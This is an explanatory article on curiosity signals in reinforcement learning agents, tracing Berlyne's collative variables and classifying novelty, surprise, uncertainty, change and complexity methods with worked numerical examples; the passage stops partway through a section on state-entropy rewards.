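# Curiosity Signals for Artificial Agents, Classified by Novelty, Surprise, Uncertainty, Change and Complexity

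## What is a curiosity signal in a learning agent?

A curiosity signal is a number that a learning agent computes from its own experience and treats as a reward. The number is high when the agent meets something new, unexpected, uncertain, changed or learnable, whether or not the experience turns out to be useful. Researchers build such signals into game-playing programs, robots and language-model agents, mostly because an agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never earn that reward.

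The idea comes from psychology and computing. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in the 1950s and 1960s that exploration depends mainly on properties such as novelty and surprisingness, which he called collative variables because they come from comparing pieces of information. In computing, Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points to AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that used hand-written definitions of "interestingness" to guide its search. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber brought curiosity into reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton proposed an "exploration bonus" the same year. Most later work on curiosity signals also uses reinforcement learning.

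### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving an agent's behaviour through trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state (such as the pieces on a board or the readings of a robot's sensors) and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that is often zero. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A policy may involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each action in each state.

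The agent's aim is the largest return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one reason to discount, which is that a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit in a task that never ends. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

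The choice of γ also changes behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the example of a column of five cells. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell, and only the bottom cell gives a reward of 1. With γ at 0, only the last step down has any value. With γ at 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer down to up, since it can still turn round and reach the goal later for the same return. With γ at 0.9, moving down from the middle is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth at most 0.729, so the agent takes the shortest path.

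Many algorithms learn to predict the return from each state. This prediction lets them credit an early move for a reward that arrives much later, as when a quiet move in backgammon prepares a win.

### Why learning stalls when rewards are rare

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would learn little about the others. The simplest remedy is to have it occasionally take a random action instead. This works well when almost every action earns some feedback, but badly when reward comes only at the end of a long, specific sequence. If ten moves in a row must all be right and each offers four choices, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts.

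The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the usual example of sparse rewards. The player moves between rooms and scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) describes such games as almost impossible for agents that explore by acting randomly, because the agent gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer to a reward.

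Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, put the difficulty into a bound. They consider policy-gradient methods, which store the policy as a set of adjustable parameters and nudge those parameters in the direction (the gradient) that raises the expected return. Suppose that no policy has more than a probability p of earning a positive reward at any step, and that no reward exceeds R. The average reward per step is then at most pR, and the expected return at most pR/(1 − γ). The gradient multiplies returns by how strongly the parameters affect the choice of action. If that sensitivity never exceeds κ, then

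length of the gradient ≤ κpR/(1 − γ).

As p approaches zero, so does the gradient, and the parameters stop changing. The assumption covers every policy, including the best one, so it is stronger than most real cases require. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a good player scores regularly but an untrained one does not. The practical result is similar, though, because an agent whose own attempts have all earned zero reward has nothing in its data to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

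One solution is reward shaping, in which a designer adds smaller rewards for steps in the right direction. This requires expert knowledge and can easily encourage the wrong behavior. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Aubret and colleagues point out that in navigation, a good local reward requires knowing the shortest path to the goal, which is what the agent has to find.

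### Where curiosity enters

A curiosity signal supplies frequent rewards without a designer who knows the way. The standard recipe adds it to the reward from the task:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward, such as points in a game, comes from the task. The agent computes the intrinsic reward from its own experience, and the weight β sets how much this reward counts toward the total. The learning algorithm stays the same, except that it maximises the discounted sum of total rewards instead of task rewards. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) uses the simplest version, with β equal to 1 and an intrinsic reward that is the sum of a novelty score and a surprise score.

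The weight on intrinsic reward, β, can determine whether an agent finishes its task. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can either finish immediately for a reward of 1 or wander and collect an intrinsic reward of 0.1 at every step. Wandering forever is worth 0.1β/(1 − 0.99), or 10β, so the agent does better by never finishing whenever β is above 0.1. Most curiosity signals reduce this problem because they fade as a place becomes familiar, but some don't fade when the agent observes pure randomness, which is known as the noisy TV problem.

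Designers usually fix the weight β by hand after trying several values. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed weight treats all states alike, although exploring from some states may lead to high task rewards and exploring from others to none. They train a small neural network to set the weight for each state, raising it where curiosity tends to precede task reward. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rare rewards, their agents learned faster and more steadily than agents with a fixed weight. However, until the agent finds its first task reward, which is the hardest part of exploration, the network has no correlation to learn from, and the weight falls back on a default that someone chose.

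Cho and Tran make the more basic objection that adding the two rewards together makes it harder to tell which action earned which reward. If the intrinsic reward is large or keeps changing, the agent may not detect that it has completed the task. In their tests, an agent that added a novelty bonus to the task reward did barely better in three discrete mazes than the same algorithm without the bonus, and it completely failed to learn a reaching task with a robot arm. They attribute these results to adding the rewards, although they tested only one novelty bonus. Their method keeps the rewards separate. Several exploratory policies each follow an intrinsic reward, and the main policy learns only from the task rewards those policies find.

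The agent can also learn without any task reward, gathering knowledge or skills that may become useful later. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* presents this as a step towards learners that do not depend on any particular task.

### Intrinsic and internal motivation

An intrinsically motivated agent does an activity for its own sake, which is different from having a motivation that comes from inside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, illustrate the difference with a child doing homework. If he works to escape punishment by his parents, his motivation is external, because it comes from other people, and extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. If he works because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal but still extrinsic. He is intrinsically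 motivated only if he enjoys a maths problem as he would a video game. These kinds of motivation can also mix. A pupil can want a good grade and like the subject, and a child who loves tennis but dislikes cycling will still ride to the court.

Intrinsic motivation in a machine has to be defined without reference to enjoyment. Oudeyer and Kaplan use a criterion from Berlyne, under which a reward is intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. By this criterion, a robot that rewards itself for a full battery has an internal but extrinsic motivation, because the reward formula must specify which sensor reads the charge. A reward for wrong predictions is intrinsic because the same formula would work on a camera, a microphone or a thermometer.

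Aubret and colleagues add that an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, whereas an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced. Winning a game of chess gives the same reward the thousandth time as the first, but a corridor that was rewarding to explore yesterday may give none today. An agent that learns from intrinsic reward therefore changes the reward it is pursuing as it learns.

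Barto doubts that a sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. In his account, the learner is only one component of an animal or robot, and every reward signal, including the one for food, arises inside the body but outside that component. The two kinds therefore cannot be distinguished by where they arise. He proposes a continuum based on how directly rewards serve survival and reproduction, with eating near one end and play near the other. He draws on simulations in which he and his colleagues searched for the reward functions that made agents fittest across many environments. Functions that also rewarded exploration and play could produce fitter agents than functions that rewarded only basic needs.

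This is a good explanation of why evolution would produce curiosity, but it is hard to apply to an algorithm, which has no ancestry to measure. Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion is more practical because anyone can check it against the reward formula.

### World models, surprisal and entropy

An agent can only find something unexpected if it has expectations, so many curiosity signals rely on a world model (or forward model), the agent's learned predictor of what follows an action. The fullest models give a probability q(s′|s, a) for each possible next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. Simpler models give a single best guess, and the agent measures how far that guess was from what happened. Both kinds keep learning as the agent acts, so any reward that depends on them changes too.

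When the model gives probabilities, two quantities from information theory turn them into numbers. Surprisal measures how unexpected one particular outcome was:

surprisal of x = −log₂ q(x)

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to it. It is zero for an outcome the agent thought certain and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The surprisals of independent events add because their probabilities multiply. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits. If an agent believes that a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.75, tails has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, and heads has a surprisal of about 0.415 bits.

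Entropy is the average surprisal the agent should expect before it sees the outcome, if its probabilities are right:

H = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x)

The bent coin's entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most possible with two outcomes, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Surprisal describes a single event that has already happened, while entropy describes a whole set of predictions. Both depend on the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. An agent that mistook the bent coin for a fair one would register 1 bit of surprisal on every toss.

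### Three rooms with lamps

A small example lets us compare curiosity signals on equal terms. An agent can enter any of three rooms, each with a lamp that is either lit or dark on each visit. Each lamp has its own fixed chance of being lit, which the agent does not know, and earlier visits do not affect later ones. The agent has no task and receives no extrinsic reward.

Before its first visit to a room, the agent regards every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform belief. Each visit then reshapes the belief by Bayes' rule. After n visits with the lamp lit on k of them, the weight the agent gives to a possible chance θ is proportional to

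θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and its prediction that the lamp will be lit next time, the average of θ under that belief, is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The formula works as if the agent had begun with two imaginary visits, one lit and one dark. The agent's history so far looks like this:

| Room | Visits | Lit | Dark | Predicted chance of a lit lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady room | 98 | 98 | 0 | 99/100 = 0.99 |
| Coin room | 98 | 49 | 49 | 50/100 = 0.5 |
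| New room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The agent's world model consists of the three predictions in the last column. The predictions for the coin room and the new room are identical, but they are based on very different beliefs. After 98 visits, the agent is fairly sure that the coin room's lamp behaves like a fair coin. The new room's lamp could be always lit, always dark or anything in between, and 0.5 is the average of those possibilities.

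## How does the classification by collative variable work?

Classification by collative variable groups curiosity signals by the property of a stimulus that they measure. The distinction matters because two stimuli can be equal on one property and differ widely on another. The coin room and the new room, for example, are equally uncertain but differ widely in novelty.

The properties come from Berlyne, who wanted to know which of several competing stimuli an animal will respond to. As Wu (2015) explains in the book draft *Computational Curiosity*, earlier psychologists had mostly presented one stimulus at a time and asked which response it would produce.

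### Berlyne's variables

In *Curiosidad y exploracion* (1970), the Spanish translation of a 1966 article, Berlyne divides the properties of stimuli into three groups. Psychophysical properties, such as colour, brightness and loudness, depend on physical energy. Ecological properties link a stimulus to food, injury and other matters of survival. Collative properties, such as novelty, surprise and complexity, depend on collating, or comparing, elements that may appear together or at different times. A red square, for example, is novel only in comparison with what the animal has seen before.

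In a 1965 passage that Oudeyer and Kaplan quote, Berlyne adds that he means subjective uncertainty, so the same object can be more uncertain or surprising to one animal than to another.

Berlyne's lists of collative variables varied over the years. Wu works from Berlyne's 1960 book and counts four main variables: novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity. Berlyne offered criteria for judging how much of each a stimulus has.

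A stimulus is more novel the less often the animal has encountered it, the longer ago the last encounter was, and the less it resembles anything else the animal has encountered. These criteria can conflict, as with a song that someone played daily ten years ago, which is familiar by count but fairly novel by recency. Berlyne distinguished short-term novelty, where the last encounter was minutes ago, long-term novelty, where it was usually days ago, and complete novelty, where the animal has never encountered the stimulus. He also distinguished absolute novelty, where the animal has perceived none of the stimulus's qualities before, from relative novelty, where it has perceived some of them.

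*Novelty Knows No Boundaries* recounts Berlyne's complaint that other psychologists had confused novelty with change, surprisingness and incongruity. He treated these three as supplements to novelty because they often accompany it but may affect exploration differently. Change is a difference in a stimulus from one moment to the next. Surprisingness arises when a stimulus contradicts an expectation created by an earlier one. Incongruity is a similar clash between things present at the same time. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, give Berlyne's example of a two-headed lady, whose extra head violates the expectations created by the rest of her. Berlyne admitted that time might play a part even here, since a viewer may look at one head and then the other.

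Later writers have not kept these terms distinct. Wu's example of incongruity is a person who gets no birthday presents after years of getting them, which looks more like surprisingness by Berlyne's definitions. *Breaking down and moving beyond novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, a commentary on a recent psychological theory, criticizes the theory for grouping incongruity, complexity, unexpectedness and uncertainty under "novelty", although their definitions differ.

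Berlyne measured uncertainty with entropy, borrowed from information theory. His method lists the stimuli that might come next, sorts them into classes, gives each class a probability and computes the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy rises with the number of alternatives and with how evenly the probability is spread over them. Berlyne tested both effects by showing people literary quotations with the names of two or three possible authors. Each name came with the number of schoolteachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly picked that author. People were more curious with three names than with two, and more curious when the teachers were more evenly divided. A 90–10 split between two authors has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, a 50–50 split has 1 bit, and an even split among three has about 1.58 bits.

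Conflict occurs when a stimulus arouses incompatible responses. Some responses are incompatible by nature, such as moving forward and moving backward. Others are incompatible because of learning (people seldom frown while shaking hands) or because attention is limited, as with reading two books at the same time. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) lists Berlyne's four criteria: conflict grows with the number of competing responses, how nearly equal they are in strength, their absolute strength, and how incompatible they are.

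Entropy depends only on the number of competing responses and how evenly matched their strengths are. If an animal's urge to approach and its urge to flee both double in strength, their relative strengths and the entropy stay the same, but the conflict is greater.

Berlyne suspected that all the collative variables motivate through conflict. In one of his experiments, people chose which questions about invertebrates they most wanted answered, and they were most curious about the animals they knew best. He had predicted this, reasoning that a familiar concept calls up more and stronger associations, which can conflict. If people simply preferred novelty, they would have been most curious about the animals they knew least. However, people may also care more about the answer when they already know the animal.

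Complexity is roughly the variety within a stimulus. It increases with the number of distinguishable elements and with how much they differ, and decreases when the viewer perceives several of them as one. A chessboard has 64 squares, but most people see one regular pattern, so it is less complex than 64 scattered shapes.

### From stimulus to curiosity in two steps

A stimulus that scores high on one of these variables is stimulating, but not necessarily attractive. In the 1870s the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed that many kinds of stimulation are pleasant at medium intensity and unpleasant when too strong. The graph of this relationship, an inverted U, became known as the Wundt curve. Berlyne built on it to argue that too little stimulation produces boredom, too much produces anxiety, and only a moderate amount produces curiosity.

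Wu turns these ideas into a two-step model for machines:

- Step 1 scores the stimulus on one or more collative variables.
- Step 2 converts the score into a level of curiosity.

Step 2 is trivial in many models, which use the score itself as the curiosity value, so the most novel or most surprising stimulus is always the most attractive. In Wu's terms, such a model follows "avoidance of boredom" but not "avoidance of anxiety", two principles that Wu and Chunyan Miao proposed in a 2013 survey, *Curiosity: From Psychology to Computation*. In most of Wu's examples, "anxiety" stands for input so random that the agent cannot learn from it.

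A model can avoid both extremes by passing the score through a Wundt curve in step 2, or by using a score in step 1 that is already low at both ends. Information gain is low at both ends because an observation barely changes the agent's beliefs when the agent already knows the answer or when there is nothing to find out.

Wu's classification has a row for each collative variable and a column for each outcome:

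| Collative variable | Avoids only boredom | Avoids boredom and unlearnable input |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Macedo and Cardoso, 1999: difference from the most similar known object. Ogino and colleagues, 2006: rarity multiplied by dissimilarity | Saunders and Gero, 2001: dissimilarity passed through a Wundt curve. Maher and colleagues, 2008: the same curve, with novelty that fades on repetition |
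| Surprise | Schmidhuber, 1991, early model: prediction error. Uğur and colleagues, 2007: closeness to the boundary between two classes. Macedo and Cardoso, 1999: improbability of an object | Schmidhuber, 1999: two agents bet against each other on predictions. Storck and colleagues, 1995: information gain |
| Uncertainty | Macedo and Cardoso, 2005: entropy of an object's unknown parts | None |
| Change | None | Karaoguz and colleagues, 2011: attention that narrows on changes and widens after failures |
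| Complexity | None | Schmidhuber, 1991, refined model: improvement in prediction over time. Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2004: improvement across similar situations. Schmidhuber, 2006: improvement in data compression. Pang and colleagues, 2009: difference in how well two representations separate classes |

Surprise and change, which Berlyne treated as supplements to novelty, have their own rows, while conflict and incongruity have none. The complexity row also differs greatly from his chessboard sense of the word. Most of its models measure how fast an agent is improving, and they count as complexity models because the agent improves fastest on moderately difficult material.

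Some models do not fit the classification neatly. Wu notes that Macedo and Cardoso's model never converts its surprise score into a curiosity value, so it stops after step 1. The model of change only redirects the robot's attention and does not score the stimulus.

### The Wundt curve as a formula

Rob Saunders and John Gero built agents that judged how interesting new designs were. Each agent kept a map of the designs it had met often and scored a new one by how untypical it was of that map. The score N then went through a formula that Wu takes from Saunders's work of 2002, in which curiosity H is a reward R minus a punishment P:

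H = R − P

R = Rₘₐₓ / (1 + e^(−ρ_R(N − R₀)))

P = Pₘₐₓ / (1 + e^(−ρ_P(N − P₀)))

The reward R and the punishment P are both sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise from zero to a ceiling, Rₘₐₓ or Pₘₐₓ. The slopes ρ_R and ρ_P set how sharply the curves rise, and each curve reaches half its ceiling at its threshold, R₀ or P₀. Punishment has the higher threshold, so moderate novelty produces reward without much punishment.

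With both ceilings at 1, both slopes at 10 and thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, the results are:

| Novelty N | Reward R | Punishment P | Curiosity H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With these settings H never falls below zero, so the strangest designs leave the agent indifferent rather than repelled. Sun and colleagues prefer a version in which the maximum aversion is greater than the maximum reward, so that extreme stimulation becomes unpleasant on balance. Raising Pₘₐₓ to 1.5 does this, and a novelty of 0.9 then gives a curiosity of about −0.32.

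The formula's weakness is that someone has to choose the thresholds, and the right choice depends on which scores the agent will meet. Suppose the agent in the three rooms measures a room's novelty as 1/(1 + n), where n is its number of visits. The new room has a novelty of 1, and the two familiar rooms have a novelty of 1/99. With the settings in the table, the agent's curiosity is 0.047 for the new room and 0.051 for the familiar rooms, so it would slightly prefer a room it has visited 98 times. After one visit to the new room, that room's novelty would fall to 0.5 and the agent's curiosity about it would jump to 0.76. Moving the punishment threshold from 0.7 to 1.3 fixes this by raising curiosity about the unvisited room to 0.95, but it also removes most of the aversion to extreme novelty that the curve was meant to provide.

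In living creatures the best level of stimulation changes with age and arousal, which it would not do in an agent with fixed thresholds. Berlyne cites a study in which eight-week-old babies preferred to look at a moderately complex chequerboard, while 20-week-old babies preferred one of 24 by 24 squares to simpler ones. To test the effect of arousal, he and his colleagues let rats press a bar that briefly changed the lighting in either a familiar or a new way. In a 15-minute session, rats injected with salt water pressed an average of 11.7 times for the new change and 4.8 times for the familiar one. Rats on methamphetamine pressed 3.9 times for the new change and 9.0 times for the familiar one. Berlyne's explanation is that the drug had already raised their arousal, so novelty pushed it past the best level.

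The human curve relating complexity to preference may not have a single shape. *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation* reports that many studies have found a preference for medium complexity, but that studies disagree on the type and direction of the relationship. In an experiment reported in *Berlyne Revisited*, 77 women without musical training rated 92 short pieces of music. After the researchers adjusted for familiarity, ratings of beauty followed an inverted U as complexity rose, while pleasantness fell and liking increased. A designer who wants to copy the human curve would have to choose which of these responses to copy.

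The coin room and the new room each have an entropy of 1 bit, so any curve applied to entropy gives them the same curiosity, whatever its thresholds. Yet the agent has a lot to learn in the new room and almost nothing to learn in the coin room. Wu's table puts Saunders and Gero's curve and Storck's information gain in the same column, although only information gain depends on whether the agent is learning.

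### Carrying the scheme over to later methods

Most of Wu's examples predate the use of large neural networks in reinforcement learning. Sun, Miao and colleagues at the same university extended the scheme to those methods in 2022. Their novelty category contains methods that count visits to a state, or estimate those counts when exact states rarely recur. Their uncertainty category contains VIME, which rewards information gain, a quantity Wu had placed under surprise. Surprise and incongruity share a category, whose best-known member is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, in which an agent rewards itself for errors in predicting selected features of the next state. A separate incongruity category contains an older method that rewards unexpected events, such as a light coming on. The complexity example is AMIGo, in which a "teacher" network sets goals that are neither too easy nor too hard for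 a "student". The change example is RIDE, which rewards actions that noticeably alter the agent's surroundings. Conflict is again missing, although the survey defines it.

One of the recommender systems in the survey follows Berlyne's criteria for novelty unusually closely. It scores a song by how often and how recently the listener has played it or its artist, and by how similar it is to what the listener has played before.

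Sun and colleagues dropped Wu's two columns, and at least one of their entries, an agent called SMiRL, would fit neither. SMiRL earns reward for reaching states it estimates to be probable, which helps it keep its balance while walking. It avoids too much stimulation but does not try to avoid boredom.

They mainly criticise nearly all the methods for using a single collative variable, treating more of it as better, and including nothing that corresponds to aversion. They recommend combining several variables nonlinearly and penalising overly intense stimulation. Combining variables could help an agent tell the coin room from the new room, since a novelty score separates them where entropy does not. The case for a penalty is weaker, because a signal such as information gain already fades on pure noise. Penalising intensity could also drive the agent away from unfamiliar things it could learn.

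## How do agents measure novelty?

An agent measures novelty by comparing its current observation with a record of earlier ones. The record can be a set of stored examples, a table of visit counts or a neural network trained on past observations. Few methods capture all three of Berlyne's criteria: frequency, recency and similarity.

Agents measure novelty against a record of what they have observed, so they do not need a world model that predicts the results of their actions. Many novelty signals therefore take little compute, and an agent can use them to explore places it does not yet understand.

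### Similarity to stored examples

Saunders and Gero's design agents keep their record in a self-organising map, a grid of typical examples. When an agent encounters a new design, it finds the closest example on the grid and moves that example and its neighbours slightly towards the design. Common designs therefore end up with close matches on the map, while unusual designs are far from every example.

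Macedo and Cardoso's agents, which explore unknown surroundings and map interiors, remember individual objects instead. As Wu describes the method, an agent turns each object's structure into a numerical code and compares two objects by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which their codes differ. The codes 10110 and 10011, for example, have a Hamming distance of 2. An object's novelty is its distance from the most similar object in memory. If memory holds an exact match, the novelty is zero, whether the agent saw that object once, long ago, or sees it every day.

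### Habituation

Agents can measure novelty through habituation, which Belikov (2026) defines in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* as a weakening response to a harmless, recurring stimulus. In many models the response also recovers while the stimulus is absent, so the novelty score depends on how often and how recently the agent met the stimulus.

Merrick and Maher attached a habituation function to a self-organising map to control characters in virtual worlds. Their map stores events, meaning changes from one state to the next, so a character can find a familiar object novel when the object does something unusual. A Wundt curve converts the novelty score into the character's reward. Each interesting new event disturbs the character's routine, as the designers intended, because they wanted varied behaviour. Merrick also used the method in robots with reconfigurable bodies,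 which then explored changes in their own structure.

Ogino and colleagues built a robot that learns the names of objects from a caregiver. For each object, the robot multiplies two scores, one for how rarely it has seen the object's visual features and one for how weakly it associates those features with names it has already learned. It attends to the object with the highest product. In their experiments, the robot learned words faster this way.

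### Counting visits

A simpler approach ignores similarity and counts visits. A common bonus for a state with N earlier visits is

bonus = 1/√(N + 1)

Of the three rooms with lamps, the steady room and the coin room have 98 visits each, so each gets a novelty bonus of 1/√99, or about 0.10. The new room gets a bonus of 1.

The bonus is proportional to 1/√N because the error in an average of N samples shrinks at that rate, so the bonus tracks the uncertainty left in the agent's estimates of what a state offers. Strehl and Littman used a bonus of this form in 2008 and proved a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best behaviour. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N cannot give a similar guarantee, because the agent stops exploring too soon. After 100 visits, 1/N has fallen to 0.01, while 1/√N is still 0.1.

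These proofs apply to worlds small enough for a table of states. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, and two images that differ by one pixel count as different states. Nearly every image the agent sees therefore has a count of zero and gets the full bonus, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer one direction over another.

### Pseudo-counts

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the table with a density model, a learned model that assigns a probability to each possible observation based on the observations so far. The model generalises, so an image that resembles many earlier ones can have a fairly high probability even if the agent has never seen it.

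An agent can measure an image's novelty by how much the probability its model assigns to the image rises after the model learns from it once. This rise is large when the model has seen little like the image, and shrinks to almost nothing as the model gains experience. A low probability alone doesn't show that an image is novel, because in a varied world every image is improbable.

Let ρ be the model's probability for an image before it learns from it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. Suppose these probabilities came from ordinary counting, with N earlier sightings among n images. One more sighting would raise both numbers by 1:

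ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 2/101, then N = 1 and n = 100. The model behaves as if it had seen the image once in 100 images. If ρ is again 0.01 but ρ′ is only 0.0101, then N is about 99. The image is equally improbable in both cases but much more familiar in the second.

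The formula agrees with ordinary counting in simple cases. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyzes a predictor that adds one imaginary sighting to each possible observation, much as the agent in the three rooms does with its lamps. The pseudo-count is then exactly N + 1, where N is the real count, and the bonus is 1/√(N + 1).

For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is an image's pseudo-count. An image earns 0.5 when N is 0 and about 0.05 when N is 1, so most of the reward comes from the first sighting.

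They tested the pseudo-counts in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames (single screen images) and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, grew roughly in line with the real count and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them differed from the ratio between the real counts. Pseudo-counts are therefore more useful for ranking images by familiarity than for estimating how often each has been seen.

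The method also restricts the choice of density model. If learning from an image lowered the probability the model assigned to it, the pseudo-count would be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which computed pseudo-counts with neural networks, adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. If the millionth image changed the model as much as the tenth did, familiar scenes would keep getting low counts.

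### Hashed counts

*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) kept the table of counts but grouped similar states first. A hash function turns each state into a short code, and the agent counts how often each code has occurred. The simplest version, SimHash, multiplies the state's numbers by a matrix of random values and keeps only the sign of each result. A matrix with k rows gives a code with k binary digits. Similar states usually share most signs, so they often get the same code.

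The length of the code determines how finely the agent distinguishes states. In the game *Frostbite*, the average score was 3,326 with 16-digit codes, 4,683 with 256-digit codes and 1,117 with 512-digit codes. Short codes merged situations that differed in important ways. The longest codes captured trivial details of the image, so every state appeared new.

With hashing, as with all visit bonuses, the agent earns the bonus for a new state only after reaching it, so its first discoveries still depend on chance.

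### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did without counts altogether. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network starts with random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to imitate it. For each new frame, the agent does the following:

1. It rescales the frame by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, then limits each value to between −5 and 5.
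2. It passes the frame through the target network, which outputs a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
3. It passes the same frame through the predictor network, which outputs a guess at that list.
4. It takes the squared distance between the two lists as the bonus, and divides it by a running measure of the size of past intrinsic returns to keep the scale steady.
5. It adjusts the predictor's weights to make the error smaller.

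The agent trains a predictor to output a fixed code for the present frame. The predictor becomes accurate on frames like those it has trained on but remains inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error works as a novelty score. Because this score is a prediction error, the method is a borderline case between novelty and surprise, although the agent is not predicting a future event.

A good enough predictor might learn to copy the target network on every input, including frames it has never seen, and the bonus would then vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured the error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so the predictors had not learned to copy the target on every input.

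The agent also adds up its intrinsic rewards and its game points separately. The intrinsic return continues past "game over", because otherwise the agent would avoid a dangerous jump towards an unseen room. The return from game points stops at "game over" so that the agent can't profit from collecting an easy early reward, dying on purpose and repeating. In tests without any game reward, agents whose intrinsic return continued past the end of a game found more rooms than agents whose return stopped there.

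The bonus falls with familiarity, but at no particular rate. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network and that the signal eventually disappears as the predictor adapts. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, tie the rate to the number of visits by adding noise to the target. Each time the agent visits a state, the target's output is a fresh random draw around a fixed mean μ, with variance σ². The predictor's best answer after n visits is the average of the n draws, and its expected squared distance from μ is

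σ²/n

The agent's bonus is the squared distance from μ. With σ² = 1, the expected bonus is 1 after one visit and 0.01 after 100. With σ² = 0, the method is ordinary random network distillation.

The calculation assumes a predictor that fits each state perfectly, but a real network also makes errors because it is still learning. Kolter and Ng found that a bonus that decays as 1/n shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal exploration. Taking the square root of the bonus would restore the 1/√n rate.

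### Novelty within one episode

A novelty bonus that fades permanently can leave an agent with no reason to return to a familiar room that leads somewhere unexplored. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with two novelty scores, one for the current episode, such as a single game, and one for all of the agent's episodes.

For the episodic score, the agent starts each episode with an empty memory. At every step it converts its observation into a list of features, compares the list with its k nearest neighbours in memory and then stores it. Each neighbour at distance d contributes a similarity

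K = ε/(d²/m² + ε)

where m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th neighbour and ε is 0.001. A neighbour identical to the present observation contributes 1, and one at distance m contributes about 0.001. The sum of these similarities acts as a visit count, and the reward is

episodic reward = 1/(√(sum of K) + 0.001)

With ten neighbours, the reward is about 0.32 for an observation identical to all of them and about 9.9 for one at distance m from all of them.

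The agent then multiplies the episodic reward by a lifelong factor from random network distillation. The factor is above 1 when the distillation error is above average, and the agent limits it to between 1 and 5. Places the agent has never seen before can earn up to five times the episodic reward. Places it has seen in many earlier games still earn the full episodic reward on the first visit in each new game.

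This intrinsic reward never disappears, so it could permanently distract the agent from its task. Badia and colleagues therefore trained one network to represent 32 policies, with weights on the intrinsic reward ranging from 0 to 0.3. The policy with zero weight is trained only to score points, but it benefits from what the network learns from the other policies' exploration.

### Spreading visits evenly

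Another approach rewards the agent for visiting all states about equally often. The agent maximises state entropy, the entropy of the distribution of states it visits. In the three rooms, visits of 98, 98 and 0 give an entropy of 1 bit. Equal numbers of visits would give about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three rooms, so the agent should go to the new room.

With images or robot positions, the agent can estimate this entropy from distances. If a state's nearest neighbours are far away, the agent has rarely been in that region. Aubret and colleagues describe a method called APT, which gives each new state the reward

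log(1 + average distance to its K nearest neighbours)

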